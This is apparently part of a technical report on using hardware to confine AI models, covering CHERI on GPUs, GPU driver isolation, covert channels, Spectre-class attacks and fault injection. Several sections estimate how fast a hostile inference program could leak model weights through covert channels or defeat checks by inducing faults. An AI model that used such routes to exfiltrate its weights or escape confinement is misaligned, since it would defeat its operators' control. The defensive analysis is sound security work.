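CapChecker does not yet work with the accelerators that run most large models. Cheng and colleagues assumed that only the CPU allocates memory, which excludes GPUs and Google's TPUs. Cerebras's AI chips would fit the design better because their cores leave memory allocation to the CPU, but the team did not test one. *Towards Heterogeneous CHERI Compartmentalization* (Cheng, April 2026) still listed dynamic memory management as future work. Cheng and colleagues also assumed that the kernel, the drivers and the hardware are trustworthy, and they left out side channels and physical attacks. A driver that sent the wrong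 capability, or failed to remove an old one, would defeat the protection.

### Capabilities inside a GPU

GPUs need memory protection for the same reasons as CPUs. *CHERI-SIMT* (Naylor, Joannou and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that found 13 buffer overflows in 175 GPU programs from standard test suites. Some GPU programs can also use the memory of the CPU program that started them, so an overflow on the GPU can corrupt that program's data.

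Naylor and colleagues argue that a checker outside the GPU would not help much. It could not identify which buffer each access was for, so it would have to allow any access that any of the program's capabilities permitted. It also could not check the fast memory inside the GPU. They therefore built CHERI into a GPU core.

Earlier researchers had rejected CHERI for GPUs because it doubles the size of a register. NVIDIA's GA100 can run more than 250,000 threads (separate streams of instructions) at once, each with its own registers, and these already take up a large share of the chip.

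Naylor and colleagues reduced the storage that capabilities need on a GPU by sharing data between threads. GPU threads run in groups of 32 that normally carry out the same instruction together. When a group reads 32 weights from one array, each thread uses a different address, but all 32 have the same bounds and permissions. On the team's 32-bit GPU, the bounds, permissions and tag take 33 bits per thread, or 1,056 bits for the group. If they are identical across the group, the hardware can store them once.

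In its simplest form, CHERI increased register storage by 103%. Sharing the repeated fields cut the increase to 14%. None of the 14 test programs kept capabilities in more than half of their registers, so the team forecasts that a compiler enforcing this limit could reduce it to 7%. They also moved rarely used operations, such as setting bounds, into a unit that all the threads share. The remaining extra logic for each of the 32 processing lanes is slightly larger than a multiplier.

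The GPU programs needed only recompiling and ran 1.6% slower on average. That is far less than the slowdown for databases on Morello, which makes sense because GPU programs mostly process arrays of numbers and seldom store pointers.

For comparison, the team rewrote the same programs in Rust, a language that checks array bounds in software. The Rust versions ran 46% slower than the C++ versions, and the bounds checks accounted for 34%. The Rust compiler could not remove many of the checks because it could not determine that a thread's number would always fall inside the array. But software checks can slow programs down much less in a language designed for them, such as Futhark, which replaces individual memory accesses with operations on whole arrays. Futhark's developers report an average slowdown of 6% on GPUs.

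If capabilities worked on a full-sized GPU, the inference program could pass the GPU a read-only capability for the weights, and the limit would apply to any machine code that ran there, including routines written by an agent. Capability rules should hold for hostile code on a GPU as they do on a CPU, but Naylor and colleagues considered only attacks that exploit out-of-bounds accesses and left untrusted GPU code for later work.

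The prototype is also much simpler than a datacentre GPU. It has no caches and only one core, while the GA100 design has up to 128. It protects against out-of-bounds accesses but not against stale pointers. Its 32-bit addresses can cover at most 4 GiB, less than a hundredth of the size of Llama 3.1's weights. The team expects CHERI to add little memory traffic in a larger GPU because it added little in the prototype, but nobody has built a larger one to test this.

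### NVIDIA's GPUArmor

*GPUArmor* (Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues, 2025) proposes protecting GPU memory without larger pointers. The system keeps a separate table with the starting address and size of every allocation. The compiler adds an instruction that looks up the right entry, and another that checks each access against it.

If a pointer has moved past its own allocation into the next one, looking up its current address finds the neighbour's entry, and the access appears valid. The compiler therefore tries to trace each pointer back to the one it came from and look that up instead. It could do this at least partly for about 91% of the checks. For the rest, GPUArmor relies on a tag in the pointer's spare upper bits, as in memory tagging. With 126 usable tags, about one bad access in 126 gets through because its tag happens to match, so the tags catch 99.2%.

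NVIDIA's team simulated a GA100 running 28 real GPU programs. Some had more than 1,000 allocations, but none used more than a handful at a time, so an eight-entry cache made most lookups fast. The average slowdown was 2.3%, excluding the effect of the extra instructions themselves, which the team put at less than 5%. A version for software that can't be recompiled relies on the tags alone and slowed the same programs by 2.2%.

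| | CapChecker | CHERI-SIMT | GPUArmor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it checks | Between the accelerator and memory | Inside the GPU core | Inside the GPU core |
| Tested on | Small accelerators on a reprogrammable chip | One 32-bit GPU core on a reprogrammable chip | A simulated NVIDIA GA100 |
| Average slowdown | 1.4% | 1.6% | 2.3%, plus the effect of the added instructions |
| Stale pointers | Left to the driver | Not covered | Always caught until the memory is reused, then 99.2% |
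| Hostile code on the accelerator | Confined to its task's buffers | Should be confined, but not tested | Outside the design's aims |

GPUArmor looks easier to adopt than CHERI-SIMT because it keeps the existing pointer format and its designers work for the company that would have to build it. It also catches most uses of stale pointers. It may well be the better choice for finding and containing bugs in today's AI software.

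It is less suitable for confining hostile code. Ibn Ziad and colleagues assume a program with memory errors, not one written to evade the checks. The table offers no protection if the program's instructions never consult it, and the hardware leaves some pointers unchecked for compatibility. A GPU's own page tables would still apply, but they are coarse.

GPUArmor also treats each allocation as a single object. Machine-learning software often requests one large block of GPU memory and divides it up itself, so an overflow from one piece of that block into another would pass the check. With CHERI, developers could adapt the software to give each piece its own bounds.

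### Moving the GPU driver out of the kernel

All three designs depend on the driver to some extent, and GPU drivers are a weak point. One Linux GPU driver has more than three million lines of code, according to *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* by Metzger, Markettos and colleagues. Google found that four of the nine previously unknown flaws that let attackers gain extra privileges on Android in 2023 were in GPU drivers. Yet every major operating system runs part of the GPU driver in the kernel, because developers believe moving it out would make it too slow.

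Compiling the kernel for CHERI would stop many driver bugs from becoming attacks, but it would not stop a deliberately altered driver. The kernel gives drivers capabilities for kernel records, and a malicious driver could use them to give administrator rights to a program without exceeding the capabilities' bounds.

Metzger and colleagues moved the driver for Morello's GPU into an ordinary process but kept two jobs in the kernel. The first is managing the GPU's own page tables, because a driver that controlled them could let the GPU read any program's memory. A small, separately reviewed part of the kernel manages these tables and adds only pages that the kernel has set aside for GPU buffers. The second is the first response to each interrupt, because waiting for the driver process would take too long. The kernel responds by running a short program from the driver in a sandbox.

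The driver still needs the GPU's control registers, but some of these set the location of the page tables. The kernel gives the driver a capability that covers most of the registers and ends just before those. An ordinary page table could do this only if the two groups of registers were on different pages. Whoever sets the bounds must still know which registers are dangerous, and old GPUs sometimes had several routes to the same register. The team had no official documentation for this GPU, so they could not rule out a hidden route.

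The evaluation compared two versions of the new driver with the original. One ran in a normal process with its own address space. The other shared an address space with the programs that used it, and CHERI isolated them from each other.

| Slowdown compared with the kernel driver | Separate process | CHERI compartment |
|---|---|---|
| Computing programs, average | 7.9% | 6% |
| Computing programs, worst case | 48.2% | 36.6% |
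| Graphics programs, average | 5.5% | 5% |

CHERI's advantage here is modest. Most of the gain in security comes from moving the driver, which engineers could also do on today's processors.

The slowdown depends mainly on how often a program sends work to the GPU. If a program makes s submissions and each takes t seconds longer, it loses about s × t seconds. This loss is negligible for programs that run long GPU computations but large for those that run many short ones. A program can hide the delay by preparing its next submission while the GPU is still running the previous one. Bundling GPU commands would reduce the number of submissions, so it would help here as well as with a separate hypervisor core.

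Splitting one small driver increased the kernel code from 3,209 lines to 4,511. But only 822 of those 4,511 lines are specific to this GPU, and other drivers could share the rest. If the same split worked for a driver with millions of lines, it would remove much code from the trusted computing base. It might also make a proof of Guillotine's hypervisor more feasible.

The tests used a mobile GPU with only one CPU core switched on, and the operating system had no protection against stale pointers. Sharing addresses safely would also need a processor change to block some leaks through speculative execution. A driver outside the kernel still controls the GPU. An attacker who took over that driver could probably tamper with a model's work or read its data in GPU buffers, but could not seize the whole machine.

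### Granting one device at a time

The question of who may use a device's registers also applies to network cards, sensors and power switches. CHERIoT, the version of CHERI for very small processors, uses capabilities to control this access. A device's registers are a short range of addresses, so a capability for exactly that range permits use of that device and no other. Chisnall explains that these processors have no page tables, and that an address that passes the capability check goes straight to the hardware. Nobody can therefore redirect the capability to another device by changing a page table.

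Engineers usually build all the software for such a chip as a single firmware image, and CHERIoT fixes each compartment's initial grants during the build. An auditor can examine the image before it goes onto the chip and list which compartments may use which devices.

Suppose an operator uses a CHERIoT chip to control the power supply of an AI server. The firmware has one compartment for the network, one for the temperature sensor and one for the power switch. The auditor checks that only the power switch compartment has a capability for the switch's registers. An attacker who took over the network compartment could not operate the switch directly, whatever code they ran.

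The auditor must also check whether the network compartment can call the power compartment and ask it to turn the server back on, which might make the power compartment a confused deputy. The list shows which compartments can make that call, but someone must read the power compartment's code to see how it responds. The auditor must check devices that use DMA too. A compartment that controls such a device can program it to copy any memory the device can reach, so a capability for a few bytes of registers may give as much access as one for all of memory. Unless something like CapChecker or an IOMMU limits the device, the auditor should treat that compartment as trusted.

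A server that loads new models, drivers and tools every week has no single image to audit in this way.

### Shared memory and GPU clusters

Datacentres are beginning to share memory between machines as well as inside them. Compute Express Link (CXL) is an industry standard that lets processors and accelerators use memory attached to other devices. Stark and colleagues examined version 3.0, released in 2022, and found its protection much coarser than an IOMMU's. Depending on the type of shared memory, each machine or device can use only 8 or 16 regions per memory device, so the regions must be large. An administrator can hide blocks within a region, but each block must be at least 64 megabytes, or about 16,000 ordinary pages.

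CXL 3.0 also lets devices read one another's memory without a standard way to restrict this. Stark and colleagues say that its design implicitly relies on every machine and device being trustworthy. They suggest using capabilities to restrict access. A validity tag has no effect on a device that does not enforce CHERI's rules, so they favour cryptographically signed tokens, which the memory device would check on each use. The software gateways for agents use similar tokens, but nobody had built these checks into memory hardware when Stark and colleagues wrote.

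No published system appears to extend capability protection across a full datacentre GPU cluster, and none of the designs above comes close. Llama 3.1's weights alone would fill at least eleven GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Those GPUs exchange intermediate results directly, and NVIDIA's software also lets them read from storage drives and open their memory to network cards without involving the CPU. A complete design would have to check all of these paths, even though the GPUs allocate their own memory and an attacker might control their drivers.

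For now, an operator can assign whole GPUs and whole machines to a model. Amazon's cloud service allocates GPUs to customers this way and lets them control the drivers. Chisnall argues that complete isolation is easy, and that the difficulty begins when two isolated programs have to communicate. With IOMMUs and network rules around the assigned hardware, the operator has a reasonable chance of keeping an AI system on its own accelerators. But that hardware is then effectively one compartment, so an attacker who takes over any GPU in it may be able to reach the weights on the others.

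## Side channels and covert channels

An inference program with its own GPUs usually still shares a CPU with other software. Capability checks limit which of that software's memory the program can read, but they do not stop it from timing its own work to infer what the other software is doing, or from changing its own behaviour in a way the other software can notice. The proofs about CHERI's instruction sets do not cover either behaviour, because an instruction set does not specify how long each instruction takes. The proofs therefore do not settle whether CHERI confines a hostile program.

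### Caches, prediction and transient execution

Main memory is much slower than a processor, so processors keep copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories. When a cache is full, new data displaces old data, and a program that needs the old data again has to wait for main memory. Programs that share a cache therefore affect each other's speed.

Processors also save time through speculative execution. When a program reaches a branch, where the next instruction depends on a result that is not ready yet, the processor predicts the outcome from past behavior and works ahead. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards this work, called transient execution, and starts again from the branch. Transient execution never changes the values the program reads, but it may load data into a cache or alter a predictor, and the processor does not undo those effects.

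Researchers had known since the early 2000s that encryption keys could leak through caches. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attack that use transient execution to read data the attacker has no right to access. Spectre attacks induce incorrect predictions in the processor, while Meltdown attacks exploit processors that use data before they finish checking permission for it.

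### Leaking in and signalling out

Information can leak into or out of a compromised component. Suppose an attacker has taken over the image decoder from the earlier example, and the output service holds a secret key for its network connection. If the decoder works out the key by timing, the key has leaked into the decoder through a side channel. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) defines a side channel as one where the sender, here the output service, leaks information unintentionally.

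Suppose the attacker controls the inference program, which is allowed to read the weights, and also runs an ordinary program on the same machine. If the inference program varies its use of the cache so that the second program can recover the weights by observing it, the inference program is using a covert channel.

Defenders have more options against side channels than against covert channels because they control the program that leaks. They can rewrite its code so that secrets never affect its timing, or change the processor so that transient execution cannot access the secrets. The leak is also unintentional, so the attacker has to pick a weak signal out of the noise at whatever rate the program emits it.

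A willing sender can choose whichever shared resource carries the strongest signal, repeat its message, and agree on an encoding with the receiver. The defender cannot fix the leak by rewriting the sender's program, because the attacker wrote it. The only general remedy is to remove everything that the sender can influence and the receiver can measure. This makes covert channels harder to prevent than side channels. For example, in 2018 Ge and colleagues thought side-channel attacks through the connection between processors and memory were probably infeasible, yet a willing sender could use the same connection as a fast covert channel.

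Covert channels matter only if the program has no easier way to send data out. Ge and colleagues gave up on preventing them in public clouds, where customers' virtual machines can communicate with the outside world anyway. The same is true of an agent with open access to the web. Covert channels are a greater concern when the operator has carefully restricted the output service.

### CHERI's record against Spectre and Meltdown

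The CHERI team published its first assessment a month after Meltdown and Spectre were disclosed. In *Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI)*, Watson, Woodruff and colleagues (2018) pointed out that a capability holds its bounds in the same register as its address, so the processor has the information it needs to check an access even when executing speculatively. CHERI could stop Meltdown and the Spectre variant that bypasses software bounds checks, provided that the processor finished every capability check before the access had any visible effect on timing. The team had not foreseen this benefit when it designed CHERI.

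They expected capability checks not to help in this way against Spectre attacks that mislead the processor about where a jump will go. The predictor guesses before it has either the instruction or the target address, so there is no capability yet for it to check.

The team later tested CHERI-Toooba, an experimental processor that runs instructions speculatively and out of order. The first six classes in the table come from *Fast and secure compartmentalisation on CHERI*, by Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues. The team discovered the seventh, Meltdown-CF, in separate work.

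| Class | What goes wrong | CHERI-Toooba |
|---|---|---|
| Spectre-PHT | Prediction of whether the program takes a branch | Safe when the branch is a bounds check and every pointer is a capability |
| Spectre-BTB | Prediction of where a jump goes | Vulnerable |
| Spectre-RSB | Prediction of where a function returns | Vulnerable |
| Spectre-STL | Prediction of whether a load depends on an earlier store | Vulnerable |
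| Meltdown-US-CHERI and Meltdown-GP-CHERI | Permission checks | Safe |
| Meltdown-CF | Checks on a newly changed capability | Vulnerable until the team changed the design |

The condition on Spectre-PHT matters because software also uses branches for decisions that a pointer's bounds don't encode, such as whether a user may see a record.

### The Capability Speculation Contract

CHERI-Toooba broke the condition that the team had set in 2018. When an instruction changed a capability, the processor passed the result to later instructions one step before it finished checking the change. In 2024, *Safe Speculation for CHERI*, by Fuchs, Woodruff and colleagues, showed that one compartment could use this gap to read another's memory, an attack called Meltdown-CF (for "capability forgery"). On the slow prototype, the attack read 1.4 bytes a second without errors. The processor always discarded the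 forged capability, so the theorem about reachable sets still held, but by then the secret had left a trace in the cache.

The Capability Speculation Contract is a rule for processor designers. Every memory access, even during transient execution, whose results the processor later discards, must be authorized by a capability that the program already holds for certain or could load by following those it holds. This confines transient execution to the program's reachable set. Designers also do not have to list every possible side channel, because data that never enters the core cannot leave traces there.

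CHERI-Toooba needed two changes to satisfy the contract. The first was to finish checking a capability before passing it on, and to clear its validity tag if it failed. This took no extra time, and the draft RISC-V standard for CHERI has adopted the tag-clearing rule. The old design also predicted the bounds on the program's code along with the destination of each jump, so a wrong prediction could start running another compartment's code. The second change was to assume that the bounds stay the same and discard the work if they have changed.

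The second change slowed a standard set of programs by 3.43% on average. It also reduced the logic by about 5%, because the processor needed to store fewer copies of the bounds. Arm's Morello handles the same problem differently, with a slowdown of 10.7%. It provides only part of the protection, although Arm was not aiming to provide it.

Fuchs and colleagues found the violations by running random sequences of instructions and watching for memory accesses that no capability allowed. About 2.5% of 2,000 sequences exposed a fault in how the original design handled data. After the changes, the same tests found none of the known faults, but the researchers acknowledge that such testing can miss cases.

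The contract has two gaps. It does not cover covert channels, because Fuchs and colleagues assume that the victim is not cooperating with the attacker. It also does not protect a secret from mistakes in the program that is entitled to read it, as *SCHERI* points out. For example, the output service holds a capability for its own key, so the contract lets it load the key during transient execution. If a wrong prediction then makes the service use the key as part of an address, the cache will hold a trace that another compartment might detect.

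### Compartment identifiers and CID sealing

One way to prevent such wrong predictions is to stop compartments from influencing each other's predictors. A processor can already label predictor entries with the process they came from, but CHERI compartments often share a process. So in 2018, Watson and colleagues proposed giving each compartment an identifying number, or CID, in a special register.

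*Toward transient-execution attack mitigations on CHERI* (Fuchs, 2025) describes a design called CID sealing, in which each capability contains a 10-bit compartment number. The capability for the running code determines the current compartment. A program can use another capability only if that capability's number matches the current compartment's or is zero, which marks it as shared. The processor treats all other capabilities as sealed.

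The main advantage of compartment ID (CID) sealing comes when one compartment calls another. For a short time, the processor is still finishing the caller's instructions while it starts on those of the called compartment. With sealing, the CID changes in the same step as the code capability, so the processor can match each instruction to its compartment and use only that compartment's predictions for it.

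The simpler solution is a barrier, an instruction that makes the processor finish everything in progress before it continues. On Morello, a barrier took up to 94 cycles, while the compartment switch itself took about 59. Setting the compartment number through a special register on CHERI-Toooba added 42 cycles to each call and return. CID sealing added no measurable delay and increased the chip's register use by 2.37%.

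Those figures are promising, but Fuchs measured the delay with the new access checks switched off, because nobody had yet adapted the software to them. The security argument is also based on the design rather than on tests. In a separate experiment, Fuchs divided the predictors among two, four or eight compartments, and a web server ran at about the same speed as before. Nobody had tested that division together with CID sealing when the thesis appeared.

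Ten bits allow 1,023 compartments besides the shared number. A system that needs more must reuse numbers, but first make sure no old capability with the same number still works. Software must still clear secret data from registers before a call, because CID sealing protects only capabilities.

Watson and colleagues warned that even when predictor entries are labelled, one compartment's entries can displace another's, which reveals a little about what each is doing. Giving each compartment a fixed share of the predictors avoids this, but the compartments in Fuchs's design would still share the data caches.

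### Blinded capabilities

Programmers who write encryption software already try to follow the constant-time policy, under which branches and memory addresses must not depend on secrets. This is hard because a compiler may rearrange their code into a faster version that leaks secrets. The program still gives the right answers, so the leak can go unnoticed.

*BLACKOUT* (ElAtali, Gülmez et al., 2025) extends CHERI to turn these silent mistakes into faults. A programmer marks a variable as secret, and the compiler gives the program a "blinded" capability for it. When the program loads data through that capability, the processor sets a hidden bit on the register, and any result computed from the data inherits the bit. The processor stops any program that tries to use a blinded value to choose a branch or an address, or to store one through an ordinary capability. During transient execution, the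 predictors receive zeros in place of blinded values.

BLACKOUT labels data much as SAFE does, but attaches the label to the capability instead of to every word in memory, which saves space and time. Five test programs, one of them a small two-layer neural network, ran 1.5% slower with BLACKOUT than on CHERI alone, and 23.5% slower than on the same processor with capability protection off. BLACKOUT's additions to the hardware took about 1% more logic and 5% more power.

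Neural networks suit blinding because multiplying two matrices takes the same steps whatever numbers they contain. A language model would need more work, because it normally uses each token's number as an address in a table and stops when it produces an end marker. Both operations would cause faults if the user's text were blinded, so engineers would have to replace them with slower methods. ElAtali and colleagues also exclude attacks through devices that access memory directly, so blinding would not cover work that the program sends to a GPU.

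In 2026, *SCHERI* reported two working attacks on the BLACKOUT prototype. Each function's ordinary stack capability also covers any secrets stored on the stack. The compiler ensures that the program reads those secrets only through blinded capabilities, but it cannot control what the processor does after a wrong prediction. *SCHERI* instead treats everything on the stack as secret unless the processor has marked it as public, and it proves this design secure in a formal model.

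Both designs keep an honest program from leaking its own secrets, while the Capability Speculation Contract keeps a hostile program from reaching another program's secrets. An operator would want the contract for the decoder and something like *SCHERI* for the output service and its key. Neither would stop an attacker who controls the inference program from deliberately leaking the weights through a covert channel.

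### How much a willing sender can leak

A covert channel's capacity is the number of bits in each signal multiplied by the number of signals per second:

C = b × r

If the receiver can distinguish M different signals, each signal carries b = log₂ M bits. For example, if the inference program can make another program's work either fast or slow 100 times a second, each signal carries one bit and the capacity is 100 bits a second. With four distinguishable speeds, the capacity would be 200 bits a second.

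The table compares that invented channel's rate with two measured rates. Both measurements come from attacks on uncooperative victims, so they give only a sense of scale. Watson and colleagues put Meltdown's rate at hundreds of kilobytes a second, and the table assumes 500.

| Rate | A 256-bit key | The 8 GiB model in the earlier example | Llama 3.1's 810 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 bytes a second (Meltdown-CF on the prototype) | 23 seconds | 194 years | 18,000 years |
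| 100 bits a second (invented) | 2.6 seconds | 22 years | 2,050 years |
| 500 kilobytes a second (Meltdown) | Less than a millisecond | 4.8 hours | 19 days |

Noise gives limited protection. If the receiver misreads one signal in ten, the theoretical capacity of a two-signal channel falls from 1 bit per signal to about 0.53. With a good enough error-correcting code, sending the key would take about 5 seconds instead of 2.6.

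A slow channel is therefore a serious threat to a key but almost no threat to a large model's weights. An operator who wants to protect weights can accept some leakage, as Lampson suggested, and concentrate on keeping the rate low, because a channel as fast as Meltdown could carry even Llama's weights in under three weeks. Slowing the channel is not enough to protect a key, since even at one bit a second a 256-bit key would leak in little more than four minutes. It is safer to keep the key away from the program altogether, as Airlock does by giving agents fake keys.

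Covert channels also weaken limits on legitimate channels. In an earlier example, a counter backed by a proof stopped the output service after about 4 megabytes. A covert channel of 100 bits a second would carry the same amount again in less than four days, without affecting the counter.

### Time protection in seL4

Ge and colleagues designed their defence, time protection, to work even when a program leaks information deliberately. They argue that an operating system should separate programs in time as strictly as it separates their memory. They built time protection into a version of seL4 on Arm and x86 processors.

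When the processor switches between two groups of programs, the kernel empties the small caches and predictors inside the core so that the second group finds no trace of the first. The kernel gives each group its own part of the large cache that several cores share, because emptying that cache would take too long and would not help when the groups run at the same time on different cores.

The kernel partitions the cache by choosing which memory each group of programs gets. Data from any given page can go only into certain parts of the cache, and pages that use the same parts have the same "colour". A cache of size S has S/(w × P) colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of places in the cache that each address can use. For example, a 1 MiB cache with 16 places per address and 4 KiB pages has 16 colours. If the kernel gives two groups pages of different colours, they never compete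 for space in that cache.

The colours divide main memory in the same proportions as the cache. A group with four of the 16 colours can use only a quarter of memory, so an inference program with a large model in CPU memory would need most of the colours.

The kernel can also carry signals. If two groups use the same kernel code, one can affect how quickly it runs for the other, so Ge and colleagues give each group its own copy of the kernel. The time needed to empty a cache depends on how much data the last program changed, so the kernel always waits the maximum time. It also blocks or separates interrupts, which could otherwise carry a few bits at each switch.

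Ge and colleagues report that, within the limits of current hardware, these measures remove the channels at low overhead. The main exception is the connection to memory, which they considered probably impossible to protect on that hardware. To confine a hostile program completely, they therefore let only one group run at a time across all the cores. On an AI server, this would mean pausing everything else on the CPU whenever the inference program ran. An operator might prefer to give the model a separate machine, or separate cores with their own memory.

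seL4's existing proofs say nothing about any of this. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that researchers could prove the new mechanisms correct if processor makers guaranteed certain behaviour, such as a reliable way to reset or divide every piece of hardware state that affects timing. A proof could then treat a cache as one more place where a program might store information, and build on the proof that already rules out storage channels. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) worked out a formal version of this approach, but noted that nobody had yet proved a system free of timing channels.

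Part of the difficulty is connecting claims about software to the circuits underneath. *Granite* (2026) reports the first timing proofs that build from individual circuit modules up to the instruction set and then connect to proofs about software. Such proofs could eventually supply the guarantees that time protection needs.

Meanwhile, developers have begun to run agents on seL4 without such guarantees. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) describes a system that puts every agent and every tool in its own domain, and the kernel blocks any tool call for which the agent has no capability. On two of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. Each agent also has a fixed budget of processor time, and a tool's running time counts against the budget of the agent that called it, so a hijacked agent cannot use up the others' time. But a time budget does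 not clear the caches between turns, so two agents with no permitted link between them may still be able to signal each other through the processor they share.

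## Physical faults, the supply chain and the chips that exist

Every proof in the earlier sections is about an instruction set or a circuit design. It applies to a real machine only if the manufacturer built that design and the bits stored in the chip stay the same until an instruction changes them. On a CHERI machine, if a fault flips the validity tag on 16 bytes of ordinary data from 0 to 1, the processor will treat those bytes as a capability that nobody granted.

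Researchers disagree about who should deal with physical faults and supply-chain problems. Mickens and colleagues include physical inspection in their design, while CHERI's designers mostly leave these problems to others.

### Faults that CHERI does not cover

Schreyer (2026), in *CHERI under Fault Injection*, points out that the CHERI version 9 specification excludes physical attacks, and that the Morello programme limited its security goals to defending against attackers who use software. The draft RISC-V standard for CHERI has a similar gap. RISC-V International (2024) promises in the draft that a program cannot use a corrupted capability, but adds in a footnote that the processor does not detect every possible corruption.

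Bits can flip even without an attacker. Schreyer cites a Mozilla engineer who found that roughly 25,000 of about 470,000 crash reports from a single week might have come from flipped bits in memory. An attacker can also cause faults by disturbing a chip's voltage or clock, or by aiming a laser at it. These methods need physical access, which a model doesn't have. But software can sometimes cause faults through the way it uses memory or power controls, and an agent that runs its own code might try this. Schreyer notes that these software methods are often less precise than a laser.

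In an emulator, Schreyer found that one or two precisely placed faults were enough to defeat CHERI's memory-safety checks.

This is good evidence about the logic of the design but weak evidence about real chips, because Schreyer could choose which bit to change and when. On a chip, an attacker has to hit the right spot at the right moment and may disturb other things. Schreyer therefore treats the number of faults as a lower limit and leaves tests on a real Morello board to future work. On an ordinary processor, an attacker could exploit the same software bugs without causing any faults. A more elaborate attack did not work on CHERI, partly because it would have needed many more faults.

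The result is a reason for some care if an operator is worried about what a model can do from inside the machine. It matters less for physical theft, because CHERI does not encrypt anything, and a thief with access to the server might find it easier to copy the drives that store the weights than to attack the processor's checks.

### Making the checks harder to disturb

Schreyer proposes protecting everything that CHERI's checks rely on, starting with the tags. These could be stored in error-correcting memory, which keeps extra bits computed from the data. Commonly, 8 extra bits for every 64 let the memory controller correct one flipped bit and detect two. Servers already use such memory for ordinary data. On a machine without it, the system could keep two copies of the tag table and treat any difference between them as a fault.

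For the rest of the capability, Schreyer suggests an authentication code. The processor would use a secret key to compute a short number from the bounds, permissions and other fields, and check it each time a program used the capability. With a 32-bit code, a random change would go undetected about once in four billion times. Arm processors already protect ordinary pointers in a similar way, storing the code in unused address bits. CHERI has less room, because the fields listed earlier take up 126 of a capability's 128 bits. The processor would have to store the code elsewhere, and 32 more bits would make each capability a quarter larger. Programs also change the addresses in pointers constantly, so the processor would have to recompute the code at each change or leave the address out of it.

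A fault can also make the processor skip a check while the capability stays intact. One remedy is to have two circuits do the same check and compare the results before the access goes ahead. Aircraft makers use such processors, which are expensive. A cheaper remedy is for software to add its own bounds test. The test must run before the access, because CHERI checks and writes in a single instruction, and repeating that instruction cannot undo a write.

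Either way, the attacker needs two faults instead of one. If an attacker hits the right spot once in 1,000 attempts, hitting two spots in the same attempt would take about a million attempts, provided the two faults are independent. They might not be if the two circuits are identical and side by side, because one dip in voltage could upset both. The software version helps only with programs that a trusted compiler has built. An agent that writes its own machine code can leave out the extra test, so an operator confining such code would need the hardware version.

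The last item is the bitmap in which CheriBSD marks freed blocks. If a marked bit flips back before the sweep, an old capability survives and may later reach another customer's data. Schreyer suggests error-correcting memory here too, a second copy of the bitmap, or a cryptographic check of the whole bitmap before each sweep. The check takes a lot of computation, but sweeps are rare enough to make it feasible. PICASSO's table of colours would presumably need the same protection.

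Schreyer recommends using several of these measures together with voltage and clock monitors, sealed enclosures and compartments, which limit the damage when a fault succeeds. Nobody appears to have measured the overhead of the full set on a CHERI processor.

### From design files to a working chip

A chip can also be flawed when it leaves the factory. Faily warns that the hardware supply chain is no more immune to attack than the software supply chain. Researchers have verified the circuit design of CHERIoT-Ibex, a small processor, but several companies would handle the design or the resulting chip before an operator could install it in a server.

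| Step | What could differ from the verified design | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Design files, which describe the circuit in a programming-like language | The company may have changed or added parts since the proof | Publish the files and run the proofs again on the final version |
| Design tools, which turn the files into logic gates and then a layout | A faulty or altered tool may change the logic | Use a separate tool to prove that the gates match the files |
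| Fabrication, in which a factory makes the layout in silicon | The factory may alter the circuit, or a defect may damage it | Run electrical tests, and take sample chips apart to compare them with the layout |
| Packaging and final testing, when the chip usually gets its keys and permanent settings | Someone may swap chips, copy keys or leave a debugging connection active | Keep records of each chip, X-ray the packages and test the settings |
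| Firmware, the first software to run | The installed program may not match the published source code | Reproducible builds, signatures and attestation |

The first row applies to the chips now appearing. SCI Semiconductor, a British company, uses the CHERIoT-Ibex core in its ICENI microcontroller. According to CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026), written by a co-founder of SCI, the chip adds a few features that speed up temporal safety and make interrupts more predictable. The published proofs are about the open core, so a buyer cannot assume that they cover the whole chip unless someone reruns them with these additions.

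Open designs make this possible for outsiders. lowRISC, a non-profit company, is developing a 64-bit CHERI subsystem called Mocha that can run an operating system. *CHERI Mocha* (Orensanz Martinez, 2026) describes how anyone can already download the prototype's design files and follow its test results on a public dashboard. The work continues until 2028. But a buyer cannot tell from a published design whether the chip they receive matches it.

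Fabrication is the hardest step to check. Electrical tests show that a chip gives the right outputs for the inputs tested, but a deliberate change could stay inactive until the chip receives one particular input. To look for such a change, inspectors grind a chip down layer by layer and photograph it. This is slow, and it can miss changes that leave the visible layout as it was, such as a different chemical treatment of a few transistors. It also destroys the chip, so inspectors can't check the chip that will confine the model and can only sample others. If a fraction p of the chips have been altered and inspectors take apart n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no altered chips is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 1% altered, a sample of 100 would contain none 37% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes a sample of about 300.

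An ordinary mistake is more likely than an attack through the factory, which would take access, skill and planning long before the chip reached a server. Manufacturers need a debugging connection to test their chips, and they normally disable it before sale. If they forget, the Morello theorem may not apply to that chip. An operator can check whether the connection is still enabled without examining the chip under a microscope.

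Firmware is the easiest step to check. In a reproducible build, independent groups compile the same source code and should get the same file, byte for byte. If they do, the file matches the source, unless they all used the same faulty compiler. Reviewers still have to read the source to find out whether the firmware gives the kernel too much authority.

### What attestation proves

Attestation depends on a private key, k, that the chip gets at the factory. The manufacturer certifies the matching public key. When a customer or regulator (the verifier) asks which software the machine is running, the exchange has three steps:

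1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, n, so that the machine cannot reuse an old reply.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of its firmware, h, and returns it with a signature, s = Signₖ(h, n).
3. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares h with the fingerprint it expected.

If everything matches, the verifier knows that something holding k signed h after receiving n. To conclude that the machine is running the agreed firmware on a sound CHERI processor, the verifier must also assume that only this chip holds k, that the chip fingerprinted the firmware it actually runs, and that its circuits carry out the firmware's instructions correctly.

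If someone altered a chip's circuit so that the processor skipped its bounds checks in certain conditions, the chip would still pass every test in step 3. Its firmware and fingerprint would be the same as a sound chip's, and it would sign the fingerprint with a genuine key. The signature identifies only the key, so the verifier has to trust the factory to have built the circuit as designed. The verifier also needs a reproducible build to connect the fingerprint, which is only a number, to source code that people have reviewed.

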